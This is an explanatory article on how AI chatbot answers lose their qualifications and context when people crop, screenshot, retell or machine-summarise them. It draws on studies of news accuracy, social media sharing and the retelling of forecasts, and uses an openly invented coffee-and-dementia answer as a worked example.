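# Designing AI answers that stay accurate when excerpted, screenshotted and retold

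## How AI answers reach people secondhand

An AI answer is the text that a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude produces in reply to a question. Its first reader is the person who asked, who knows what prompted the question. Other people see the answer later, often without the question. It reaches them shortened or altered, as a cropped screenshot, a sentence in a group chat, something a colleague half remembers, or a line in another chatbot's summary.

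An AI answer is accurate at the source if the whole answer is right for the person who asked. It is accurate after sharing if someone who receives a copy, a fragment or a summary ends up believing something true. A correct answer can mislead a stranger who sees only one sentence of it, and a friend who knows the subject can leave out a chatbot's mistake when passing the answer on. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of AI answers at the source but rarely after sharing, so much of the evidence about accuracy after sharing comes from experiments on news, science communication and forecasts.

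### How accurate the answers are to begin with

The broadest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 replies and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing issues were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of replies, such as missing links or links that did not support the claim. Accuracy problems appeared in 20% of replies and missing context in 14%.

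There are several reasons to be cautious about the 45% figure. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its replies against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add and which probably gave the assistants extra ways to get sourcing wrong. The graders worked for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. The assistants tested date from mid-2025 and are old by now. On the BBC's own questions, the share of replies with significant issues had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone. The 20% figure is probably more useful for secondhand readers, since someone who hears only the claim never sees the sources.

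A newer test is much narrower. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions. They put 30 of these questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging, but they cover only questions based on false stories and don't give a general error rate.

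### What a full answer carries

The following answer is invented, and so are the studies and the figure in it. Somebody asks a chatbot "Does coffee prevent dementia?" and gets six sentences:

1. Researchers have looked at this mainly by asking large groups of adults about their habits and then following their health for years.
2. People who drink two or three cups of coffee a day are about 25% less likely to develop dementia than people who drink none.
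3. Caffeine might explain part of the difference, because it acts on the brain's adenosine receptors.
4. Coffee also contains plant compounds that reduce inflammation in laboratory experiments.
5. Some of the studies report a similar pattern for tea.
6. These studies cannot show that coffee is the cause, though, since coffee drinkers may differ in other ways; most participants were older adults in Europe and North America, and the findings up to early 2026 do not all agree.

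Suppose also that sentence 2 links to two of the studies. The person then asks whether to start drinking coffee for this reason, and the chatbot replies that the evidence does not justify it.

Anyone who reads the whole answer is well served. The claim, meaning what the answer presents as true apart from the certainty it expresses, is in sentence 2, but nearly everything that limits it is in sentence 6. A qualification is any wording that limits a claim, whether it concerns certainty, scope, date, conditions or source. A hedge is a qualification that lowers the expressed certainty, such as "might" in sentence 3.

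The question asks about prevention, but sentence 2 reports a difference between two groups of people. Only sentence 6 answers the question, and its answer amounts to "nobody has shown that". If the question appears directly above sentence 2, the two together read as a yes. A question can also contain a falsehood that the answer has to correct. One of the NPR questions, Abu-Fadel writes, asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when it was Russia that had shelled it.

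Scope and date are easy to lose because they often take only a few words. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* collects cases where the chatbot itself got them wrong, but a careless sharer could introduce the same errors into a correct answer. ChatGPT told the BBC there had been seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when there had been seven in the UK alone. A reader who pastes a correct British figure without the words "in the UK" misleads people in much the same way. Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden, which joined in 2024, because it relied on a 2023 article that it cited accurately. An answer that was right in 2023 and still circulates undated two years later has the same fault, even though the chatbot made no mistake.

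Sources are often missing before anyone shares an answer. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users had made public through the chatbots' own share links. Source links appeared in 49% of the Perplexity conversations and 57% of the Grok conversations. Many people ignore links when they are there. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

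An excerpt can also leave out later turns, where a user pushes back or asks for detail and the chatbot may correct itself. The conversations that Yan and colleagues collected average 4.62 turns, but a few very long ones inflate that mean. The median is two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, so many shared conversations have no later turn to lose. Length is the more common problem. The average reply in the collection is longer than the coffee answer, at 1,115 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or about 800 English words, and a phone screenshot shows only a small part of that.

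### Four ways an answer travels

An excerpt is part of an answer that someone copies word for word, as text or as an image. A screenshot of sentences 1 to 3 reproduces the chatbot's words exactly but still misleads the reader, whatever the motive for taking it.

A shared link opens the conversation on a web page. Only this route can deliver the question, the limits, the sources and the follow-up together, but the recipient has to open the page and read to the end.

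A retelling is a person's restatement of an answer in their own words, and the listener has no original to compare it with. Someone might naturally retell sentence 2 as "ChatGPT says coffee cuts your risk of dementia," which turns a difference between groups into an effect of coffee.

A language model rewrites a text when it paraphrases, summarises or simplifies it. This can happen without anyone deciding to share the text, for instance when an email program condenses a long thread into which someone has pasted the coffee answer. News organisations have had their work rewritten for some time, and the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* shows how small the changes can be. ChatGPT described a French politician as lacking "experience" where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Perplexity stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. One of its sources had summed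 up his time in power that way, but he spent four of those years as prime minister.

The routes also combine, which makes a claim's original source hard to find. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Part of the reply relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and led to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, where the EBU graders gave up. Another part came from a satirical radio segment, which Gemini presented as fact. A screenshot of the reply would have put readers one step further from these sources.

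### Context collapse

Long before chatbots, media scholars studied a version of this problem called context collapse, in which separate audiences merge and everyone reads words meant for one of them. In the best-known study of it, *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets, what made someone seem authentic, and which subjects they would not tweet about. They sent the questions to their own followers, a sample of people posting publicly, some users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers, and the most-followed accounts on the site, and received 226 responses from 181 users. The sample was not representative, and they did not try to estimate how common each attitude was.

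Marwick and boyd's study of Twitter users describes people writing for readers they could not see. Some pictured friends, some pictured fans, and some insisted that they tweeted only to themselves. Because a boss, a mother and a college friend might all read the same tweet, users could not speak differently to each, as they would in person. They coped by avoiding certain subjects, or by mixing personal and professional posts to give each group something. Some wrote for what Marwick and boyd call the "nightmare reader", the most sensitive person who might be looking, and kept to topics safe for anybody. People also often altered the tweets they reposted, and the reference to the original author could disappear. This finding applies directly to AI answers that people copy and share.

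The part about readers applies well to chatbots. The coffee answer suits someone who asked about dementia, saw all six sentences and could ask a follow-up question, but it then reaches a neighbour who already drinks eight cups a day.

Marwick and boyd's account of the writer fits chatbots badly. They studied how people present themselves, and a chatbot has no self to present and no parent or employer to worry about. The person who shares an answer is the one managing an impression, and chooses what to crop. The company behind the chatbot has a reputation to protect, but it does not see who receives the shared answer either. A Twitter user knows while typing that strangers may read the tweet, and can hold back, whereas an answer in a private chat already exists when somebody decides to pass it on. So Twitter users' remedies do not transfer neatly to chatbots. A chatbot that wrote every answer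 for the nightmare reader would load it with warnings that the person who asked may not need.

Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea in a way that fits AI answers better. For *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)*, they studied 127 teenagers in South Korea, Spain and the UK through diaries, group interviews and observation. They argue that time and meaning collapse along with audiences: old posts appear as if they were new, and content changes meaning as others remix it. Two of the five researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in why teenagers stop posting, but that has little bearing on this point. The date in sentence 6 of the coffee answer is meant to keep an old answer from seeming new, but it only helps people who see that sentence.

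### How much sharing there is

The best numbers come from X, where Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers in public whenever a user tags it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed a random sample of 169,137 prompts and their replies from March to May 2025, using a language model to sort the prompts by purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the prompts, and requests to verify something made up 17.8%. Four in five prompts were replies in existing threads. People mostly used Grok to settle or explain something that others were already discussing, and those others could read its answer.

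The median Grok reply on X got 44 impressions (times X displayed it to someone) and no likes, reposts or responses. Bobek and colleagues conclude that mainly the person who asked reads the answer, which slightly overstates the case. Some of the 44 impressions will be the asker looking twice, but the rest suggest some onlookers, and a private chat has none. Impression counts also leave out people who see a screenshot on WhatsApp. The sample covers only the first three months after Grok arrived on X, when three quarters of users tried it exactly once.

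*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025 and found that Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes. Compared with the median of zero, this average suggests that a small number of replies get most of the attention, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Human replies in the same threads averaged more likes (54.5) and drew more responses. The difference was small for reposts and quote posts, which matter most for secondhand reading. Grok's replies averaged 3.74 reposts against 4.00 for human replies, and 0.68 quote posts against 0.55.

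Outside X, most of the evidence comes from share links. Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 shared conversations, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, so their count is a minimum. Archived copies can also remain available after people change their minds about sharing. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused trouble, describes more than 100,000 complete ChatGPT conversations that were still in the archive while OpenAI was trying to remove shared chats from Google's results.

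The collection is tiny compared with all chatbot use. By mid-2025, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, they would match all the ChatGPT turns in the collection, which span two and a half years, in under twenty seconds. The collection is also skewed, because people publish the conversations they consider presentable or useful. Roughly four in ten of its requests seek information, where a lost qualification can do harm. Whether that share holds for what people pass on privately is unknown.

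Most sharing of AI answers is probably private. The teenagers whom Sarmiento and colleagues studied shared things privately and for a short time by default, and posted in public only with deliberate effort. If adults treat AI answers similarly, most sharing happens in group chats, direct messages and conversation, where researchers can't count it. Nobody knows how many screenshots of AI answers people send for each link they share, or how many people hear an answer from a friend for each one who reads it on a screen. Readership is mostly unknown even for public links, because only Perplexity's pages, among the five platforms in the collection, showed view counts.

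## What a cropped answer or screenshot leaves out

A screenshot keeps the words on the screen but loses nearly all the interactive features around them. On the chatbot's page, the person who asked about coffee and dementia can scroll up to the question, tap the marker after sentence 2 to see the two studies, open a list of sources and read on to the follow-up. In a screenshot, the marker is visible but can't be tapped, so the recipient can see that there were sources but not what they were. Copying the sentence as text also removes the look of the chatbot's page, so the recipient may not know that a machine wrote it unless the sender adds "ChatGPT says".

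A screenshot also leaves out any later correction or update. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes a tweet in which the television presenter Yalda Hakim gave incorrect information about Queen Elizabeth's death. She apologised and deleted it, but other people were already sharing screenshots. Similarly, a screenshot of an AI answer still shows the old answer after the chatbot corrects itself two turns later, or gives a better one next month because newer sources have appeared.

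### Why people share screenshots

Zaki and colleagues propose six reasons for sharing a screenshot of a social media post: to post it on another platform, to keep evidence in case the author deletes it, to show several posts side by side, to joke with an invented post, to add comments or markings, and to discuss a post without giving its author views or likes. They argue from examples, not a survey, so they can't say how common each reason is, and none of their examples is an AI answer.

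In a study of screenshots in general, Aske Mottelson found that fewer than 40% of the screenshots people take on their phones come from social media apps. Emily Cramer and colleagues found in a survey that people mainly use screenshots to document things such as recipes, share funny posts, keep evidence and promote activities. Some people probably also screenshot AI answers as notes to themselves, crop out the question because they already know it, and weeks later send the image to somebody who doesn't.

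The six motives don't apply equally to chatbots. Facebook shows a link to a tweet as little more than a bare address, and a link to a chatbot conversation probably looks no more inviting in most apps, so a picture is the obvious choice. It also makes sense to keep a screenshot as evidence, since the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Denying a post likes and views is a relevant motive only where a chatbot's answers are public posts, as Grok's are on X.

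Commenting and marking matter most for accuracy. Zaki and colleagues write that people highlight, crop or remove parts of a post to draw attention to particular details. Someone who crops the coffee answer will tend to keep "25% less likely" and cut "most participants were older adults", because the first is more worth sending. Cropping can also happen more than once. In one of their examples, a Facebook account shared a screenshot of an Instagram post of a screenshot of a tweet. Each step brought in readers further from the original conversation, which makes context collapse worse.

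### True sentences that mislead on their own

Selective quotation is much older than the screenshot. The journalist Milton Mayer coined "contextomy" to describe how Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, printed shortened passages from the Talmud that seemed to advocate greed and murder. Every quotation leaves out context, usually without harm, but contextomy leaves out the neighbouring sentences that limit the one quoted.

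In its evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, the British Homeopathic Association quoted one paper's conclusion that "there is some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". It left out the warning immediately afterwards that the evidence was weak because the trials were poor, and that the better trials were more likely to find no benefit. The coffee answer also follows its claim with doubts, but they come four sentences later, so someone cropping it could leave them out by accident.

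A cropped answer can also lose its scope. *The media must stop using misleading headlines* (2021), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a headline on the news site Yorkshire Live about unhygienic businesses in Kirklees, a district in northern England. The article listed restaurants with hygiene ratings of zero or one star, but at first glance the headline seemed to be about every business in the district. Full Fact points out that something important often goes missing when journalists reduce an article to a few words. The same can happen when someone with less practice picks one sentence from an 800-word AI answer.

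A quotation taken out of context can leave a false impression that lingers even after people read the original passage, according to Matthew McGlone, who published two papers on this practice, known as contextomy, in 2005.

### How often the limits survive

Where a qualification appears in an answer affects whether it survives cropping, and we can show this by counting the possible excerpts of the six-sentence coffee answer. If an excerpt is any unbroken run of sentences, it can start at any of the six and end there or at a later one, which gives 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 possible excerpts.

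An excerpt that includes the 25% figure in sentence 2 can start at sentence 1 or 2 and end anywhere from sentence 2 to sentence 6, which makes 10 possible excerpts. Only the 2 that run to the end of the answer also include the limits in sentence 6. If the chatbot had put the limits in sentence 3 and moved the rest down, 8 of the 10 would include them. If it had put them in sentence 2 and kept the answer at six sentences, all 10 would.

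Putting the limits first helps less than it seems to, because when the limits are in sentence 1 and the claim is still in sentence 2, only the 5 excerpts that start at the top include both.

If an answer has *n* sentences, with the claim in sentence *i* and its limits in a later sentence *j*, the share of excerpts with the claim that also include the limits is (*n* − *j* + 1) / (*n* − *i* + 1). By this measure, a caveat at the end of a long answer is almost useless. The shared replies that Yan and colleagues collected average about 800 words, or perhaps 40 sentences. With the claim in sentence 2 and the limits in sentence 40, only one in 39 excerpts with the claim also includes the limits. With the limits in sentence 3, 38 in 39 do.

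All these figures assume that every excerpt is equally likely, which is false. People prefer short excerpts and choose sentences for their content, and a phone screen fits only a limited amount of text. The table shows what happens to the coffee answer if excerpts are limited to three sentences, or to one.

| Where the limits stand | Excerpts of any length with the claim (10) | Up to three sentences (5) | One sentence (1) |
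|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 6 | 2 include the limits | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Same sentence as the claim | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them. Short excerpts never include the closing caveat, and even a caveat in the next sentence is lost when somebody shares a single line. Only a caveat in the same sentence as the claim is always kept, provided that whoever crops the answer keeps whole sentences.

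Better wording can protect readers from careless excerpts, but it does much less against someone who deliberately edits the quotation. A *Vanity Fair* writer once described the television series *Lost*, in one sentence, as "confusing, asinine, ridiculous" and yet somehow "addictively awesome". The show's publicity quoted the magazine as calling it "the most addictively awesome television show of all time".

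### When the rest of the text is still there

Sometimes the full answer reaches the reader, with the striking sentence on top and the rest below it or behind a link, like a news headline and its article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when a headline emphasises a secondary point of its article.

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia read invented articles about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. In each article, the rate had risen slightly in the short term and fallen much more over the long term. The headline was either "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" or "Number of Burglaries Going Up", both of which were true. In a quiz afterwards, students who had read the misleading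 headline scored 46% on average, compared with 58% for those who had read the other headline on the same article.

The students also read opinion pieces, which set an expert against a layperson. Konnikova's *New Yorker* article on the study (2014) describes one in which a citizen worried about the safety of genetically modified food and a scientist answered. The headline took one side or the other. The results were the opposite of those for the factual articles. According to Pacific Standard, the headline made no difference to what students remembered, but it did change what they concluded. *How headlines sometimes matter* (Lumley, 2014) quotes the *New Yorker* account that students who had read the alarming headline predicted far higher future health costs from these foods than the evidence warranted. With the factual articles, their conclusions stayed sound, apparently because they noticed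 the mismatch between headline and article and allowed for it.

In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports. Each report had a photograph of someone in the story, such as the victim or the prosecutor, but the headline was sometimes about someone else. Students judged photographs of innocent people more harshly when the headline was about the culprit. Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations for their results: a headline steers how people read everything after it, and people struggle to revise a first impression.

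An AI answer to a disputed question is probably more like the opinion piece than the burglary article, because it sets out competing views for the reader to weigh. If so, a friend who sees one sentence and then opens the full answer may remember it well but still draw the wrong conclusion. The evidence for this is thin, because both experiments used small groups of students reading news, and the memory effect looks especially fragile. A later experiment tested 138 college students on articles about subjects such as wildfires and stem cell research. It found no overall difference in memory between articles with accurate headlines and those with misleading ones, and the effect of a misleading headline depended on the topic.

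### Sharing without opening

Many people never read the full text, including people who pass it on. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. For around 75% of forwarded links, the person sharing had not clicked first.

The researchers used data from Meta, Facebook's owner. They sorted users into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, using a score that outside researchers had based on the pages each user followed. The closer a link's content was to a group's politics, the more often people in that group shared it without clicking. The data also included 2,969 links that Meta's outside fact-checkers had found to be false, which people shared more than 41 million times without clicking. Conservatives made 76.94% of those shares and liberals made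 14.25%. The researchers attributed this difference mostly to supply, since 76% to 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites.

The 75% figure covers only the most popular links on Facebook, and people may treat an obscure article from a friend differently. The data left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and Meta had added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, from NJIT, the New Jersey university where one of the researchers works, explains that the team therefore analysed links with more than 2,395 shares, where the noise mattered less. Someone who had already read an article on the newspaper's own site would presumably count as sharing it without a click.

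The result fits someone who receives a link to a chatbot conversation with a striking sentence above it and forwards both, because the sentence serves as the headline. It doesn't describe the person who asked the chatbot, who had the answer on screen before sharing it. A shared link still offers more than a screenshot because some people will open it, but designers should expect most forwarders to have seen only the sentence above it.

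### The missing prompt

A crop that starts at the top of a chatbot's reply cuts off the request that produced it. The reply depends heavily on that request, and for three kinds of request, leaving it out can make the chatbot seem to hold a view that it was only helping the user express.

A cropped answer can leave out the leading question that prompted it. "Why does coffee protect the brain?" assumes that it does, and a chatbot that accepts this assumption will explain how caffeine might work without asking whether coffee protects the brain. The crop can also remove an instruction to argue one side, such as "I'm in a debate tomorrow, so give me the strongest case that coffee prevents dementia". A good reply to that request leaves out the doubts because the other team will raise them. Role play goes further, since a user who asks for the voice of a 1950s coffee advertiser should get cheerful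 exaggeration.

All three replies could include the line "Coffee keeps your mind sharp into old age". A stranger who sees only that line under a chatbot's logo will reasonably assume that it answered a neutral question. The chatbot has done nothing wrong in the debate or the role play. Seeing more of the reply might not help the stranger, because it may contain no qualifications. The arithmetic about where to put a qualification doesn't apply to a text that was one-sided on request.

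Cropping makes it easy to manufacture evidence that a chatbot is biased. Someone can ask for the best case for one political party, crop out the request and publish the unaltered answer as the chatbot's opinion.

Showing the prompt helps, and a sharing tool could add it to the image automatically, but readers may still lack context. The instruction that shaped the answer may be several turns earlier ("from now on, answer only yes or no"). Some chatbots also let users save instructions that apply to every new conversation but don't appear in it, so even an uncropped screenshot can leave them out. A visible question can also mislead, as the coffee question does when it appears above sentence 2.

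A screenshot of a public reply on X can also leave out the post being discussed, because people mostly tag Grok in existing threads. If a user writes "Is this true?" under a post and Grok answers "Yes, mostly", a reader who sees only those two messages can't tell which claim Grok was assessing. Someone could present the same exchange as a response to a different post.

### Fabricated screenshots

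The chatbot may also never have written the words in the screenshot. Farris and Nelson (2024) point out in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* that a shared image has no direct link back to its original. Free websites such as TweetGen produce fake posts that look exactly like real ones, and anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the text of a tweet or a chatbot's answer before taking a picture of it.

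The results can be harmless or cruel. Zaki and colleagues describe a joke tweet in the name of Southwest Airlines that spread during the worldwide Microsoft outage of July 2024. People who knew the airline's reputation for outdated computers could get the joke, but others might take it for a real announcement. They also describe a fake tweet in the name of Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, declaring that she would not regret her COVID-19 vaccination even if it killed her. Solenkova faced a wave of online harassment as a result.

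Fake chatbot screenshots appeared soon after chatbots became popular. When Microsoft and Google were launching their first chatbots, a writer for the consumer technology site MakeUseOf published a real ChatGPT conversation beside a doctored one to show how easy it was to fake. The writer estimated that doctoring it took five minutes and basic Photoshop skills.

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply is harder to check than one of a tweet, because it often has no date and a private conversation leaves no public original to find. To find an original tweet, Farris and Nelson suggest using a search engine, fact-checking sites and web archives. They also wrote software that reads the usernames and dates in a screenshot so that a computer can do the searching. On 75 test images, it grouped all the details correctly about 73% of the time.

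MakeUseOf advised checking a screenshot by asking the chatbot the same question, while accepting that the answer might differ. A matching answer makes the screenshot more believable, but a different one proves little, since the user may have typed something else first or the company may have updated the model. A link to the conversation is much better evidence because it opens a page on the chatbot company's own site that shows what the user asked.

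A screenshot of an outlandish AI answer can be genuine. In June 2026 the AI of the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. A screenshot of that answer would have looked like an obvious forgery even though it was authentic. Proving that a screenshot is genuine shows only who produced the words, not whether they are true.

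## What people drop when they retell an answer

Unlike a screenshot, a retelling may not keep the chatbot's exact words. Someone who read the whole coffee answer, including the caveats, might tell a friend only that coffee drinkers get less dementia. The friend hears the claim without any reliability information, which is information that helps a listener judge how far to trust a claim, such as the speaker's confidence or the evidence behind it.

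The "4% rule", a standard piece of advice about retirement savings, comes from a 1994 paper by William Bengen, who warned that his data were unrepresentative and that extrapolating from them was dangerous. He was later surprised at how quickly people dropped the warnings and turned his finding into a rule. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) uses this story to introduce a series of experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The experiments are probably the best evidence on what people leave out of a retelling, although the participants retold economic forecasts and not AI answers.

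### Measuring what a retelling loses

In the main experiment, 540 Americans recruited online listened to two forecasts of 60 to 90 seconds each, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer. The researchers withheld the names, New York and Walmart, so that participants couldn't look up the answer or rely on an existing opinion. The participants then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on.

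The researchers varied the claim by having the speaker predict either an increase or a decrease, and separately varied how reliable the speaker seemed. Some pairs of recordings differed only in phrases such as "definitely" versus "possibly", or "I am highly confident" versus "I am not at all confident". In other pairs, the reliable speaker was fluent, cited respectable sources and mentioned relevant credentials, while the unreliable one stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no credentials. Both methods gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

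The retellers had a financial reason to be faithful to the original. One in ten became eligible for a $20 bonus, and their chance of getting it depended on how closely their message matched the original in its effect on listeners' beliefs. Making a forecast sound more or less certain than it did in the original would hurt their chances.

Another 1,510 people heard either an original forecast or somebody's retelling, and knew which of the two it was. They estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right. Graeber and colleagues could then compare how well the two groups of listeners told the forecasts apart:

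loss = 1 − (gap between forecasts after retelling ÷ gap between forecasts in the original)

The loss would be zero if the retellings preserved every difference, making the two gaps equal, and 100% if an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast sounded identical after retelling.

For the claim, people who heard the originals put the two predictions 1.37 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person). People who heard the retellings put them 0.88 apart, a loss of about 36% (1 − 0.88/1.37). The paper gives 34% in its text and 35.5% in a graph, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. For reliability, the gap shrank from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.12, a loss of about 90% (1 − 0.12/1.18).

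In *Lost in Transmission* (2024), the study's public registration, Graeber, Noy and Roth hypothesized that retelling distorts information about reliability more than the claim itself. The ratio between the two losses varies with how the researchers paid the retellers. It is nearly three to one in the main experiment, while the 2026 version of *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* reports more than two to one across the different payment schemes.

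Two people and a language model read the transcript of each message and noted whether it stated the claim and whether it gave any indication of reliability. A single "might" counted as an indication. Depending on the reader, 87% to 95% of messages stated the claim and only 30% to 45% indicated reliability. Some retellers spoke for 200 to 300 words, longer than the original forecast, but all three readers found reliability information in only about 20% of those messages, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. These retellers used the extra words for the arguments behind the prediction.

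Even messages that mentioned reliability often left out some of the information about it. Messages with no reliability information account for only 30% to 50% of the difference between the two losses. The rest comes from messages that kept one sign of doubt or confidence but dropped several others. A friend who says "apparently" before repeating the coffee claim may therefore not have passed on how weak the evidence is.

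### Weak claims gain credibility and strong ones lose it

In these experiments, retelling made shaky forecasts more credible and solid forecasts less credible. The two shifts were about the same size, so average credibility stayed the same.

In the main experiment, people who heard the originals rated the reliable forecasts about 30 points higher than the unreliable ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the ratings were 65 and 35 (the gap is real, but these two ratings are invented). After one retelling, a 90% loss would shrink the gap to 3 points, with ratings of about 51.5 and 48.5. Listeners also didn't rate a forecast lower for being secondhand, even though the researchers had told them it was.

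Graeber and colleagues explain this with a model in which retelling adds noise, and listeners who get a noisy message lean towards what they would have assumed anyway. In simplified form:

belief after retelling = λ × belief after the original + (1 − λ) × default belief

λ, the share of the original difference that survives, is about 0.64 for the claim and 0.10 for reliability. The researchers don't rule out that the same pattern could arise if listeners found a retelling hard to interpret, gave up and picked something in the middle.

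The loss also affected what listeners thought would happen to prices and revenue. People who heard the originals changed their minds about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one. After a retelling, both kinds had about the same effect, because the reliable forecasts had lost around half their influence and the unreliable ones hardly any. Retelling made the unreliable forecasts vaguer but also more credible than they deserved to be, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

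If the same happens to AI answers, the coffee claim will sound better supported when someone repeats it at dinner than it did on the screen, and claims the chatbot was rightly certain about will sound less certain. "Never mix bleach and ammonia, because the fumes can kill you" may reach a flatmate as something ChatGPT said about cleaning products. Medicine may have a similar problem when doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. Anecdotal reports suggest that doctors often leave out how certain a diagnosis is, so the next doctor gives too little weight to confident diagnoses and too much to tentative ones.

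The experiments covered a single retelling. If a second retelling kept the same proportions, about 41% (0.64 × 0.64) of the original difference between claims would remain, but only 1% (0.10 × 0.10) of the difference in reliability. Nobody has checked whether these rates stay constant, but it hardly matters because so little reliability information is left after the first retelling.

### Why reliability does not come to mind

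The retellers thought reliability was important, even when they left it out. When the researchers asked some of them how much each kind of information would improve their chance of the bonus, the average answers were 68% for reliability and 71% for the claim. Those who had not mentioned reliability still gave it an average of 66%.

In a further experiment, the researchers instead paid retellers based on how other people scored their messages for completeness. They told half the retellers that one of the two scores would measure how well they conveyed the speaker's reliability. That group still lost 65% of the information about reliability.

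Difficulty doesn't explain the omission either. The researchers let 97 people choose whether to earn their bonus by conveying the claim or its reliability, and 62% chose reliability. Nearly everyone then passed on what they had chosen, so people can describe how reliable a forecast is when that is all they have to convey.

The retellers still remembered how reliable the original speaker was. When the researchers asked them about it after they had recorded their messages, they distinguished strong forecasts from weak ones as well as people who had just heard the forecasts. Psychologists call this cued recall, because a question prompts the memory. The retellers mostly failed at free recall, where a person has to remember something without a prompt.

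Graeber and colleagues tested this explanation by prompting people to mention reliability. Before each recording, 244 new retellers had to tick boxes confirming that they needed to convey both the prediction and its reliability. A reminder in large red letters then stayed on the screen while they spoke. Nearly 80% of their messages included reliability information.

| What the retellers were told | Loss of the claim | Loss of reliability |
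|---|---|---|
| Match the original's effect on listeners | 36% | 90% |
| Convey both the claim and its reliability | 40% | 65% |
| The same, with tick-boxes and a red reminder | 53% | 39% |

With the reminder, retellings lost about as much of the claim as of its reliability. (The claim did slightly worse, but the difference is small enough to be chance.) This was partly because the claim itself came across less well, presumably because people who gave more of their message to reliability gave less to the prediction. Listeners now judged the shaky forecasts as accurately as if they had heard the originals, but they still underrated the solid ones. On balance, the reminder is therefore useful for a claim like the one about coffee but harmful for the bleach warning, which gets vaguer while listeners still miss how certain it is.

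People repeat a claim without being prompted but need a prompt to say how reliable it is. One possible reason is that hardly anybody asks about reliability. The friend at dinner will ask whether coffee prevents dementia but won't ask how good the studies are. The researchers used a language model to identify questions in 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversations. Of the 70,974 it found, only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Among the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand, two did.

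Indirect prompts seem to make people more likely to mention reliability. When a question contained a word such as "maybe" or "definitely", 38% of the replies indicated how reliable they were, compared with 27% otherwise. The topic of conversation could explain this difference. The experiment offers better evidence because it paired the forecasts each person heard at random. Retellers were about 10 percentage points more likely to include a forecast's reliability information if the other forecast also contained expressions of certainty or doubt.

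The researchers also suggest that people have trouble recalling how reliable a claim is because reliability is expressed in similar ways across subjects. "Maybe" and "I'm not so sure" fit any subject, while an argument about building permits fits only a few. In the British conversations, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to one another than claims were. This is the most speculative part of the explanation, because the researchers measured how alike the phrases were but did not test whether people remember a distinctive qualification better than a bland one.

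### Hedged details, probabilities and longer chains

A hedge can also make people less likely to repeat the detail it qualifies. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, Liu and Fox Tree (2012) had people listen to spontaneous speech that contained precise quantities. Speakers hedged some of the quantities, put the word "like" before others and stated the rest plainly. When listeners retold the conversation to another person, they were less likely to mention the hedged quantities than the others. As with the forecasts, they left out information they remembered. When asked about the conversation, they remembered the hedged quantities better than the others.

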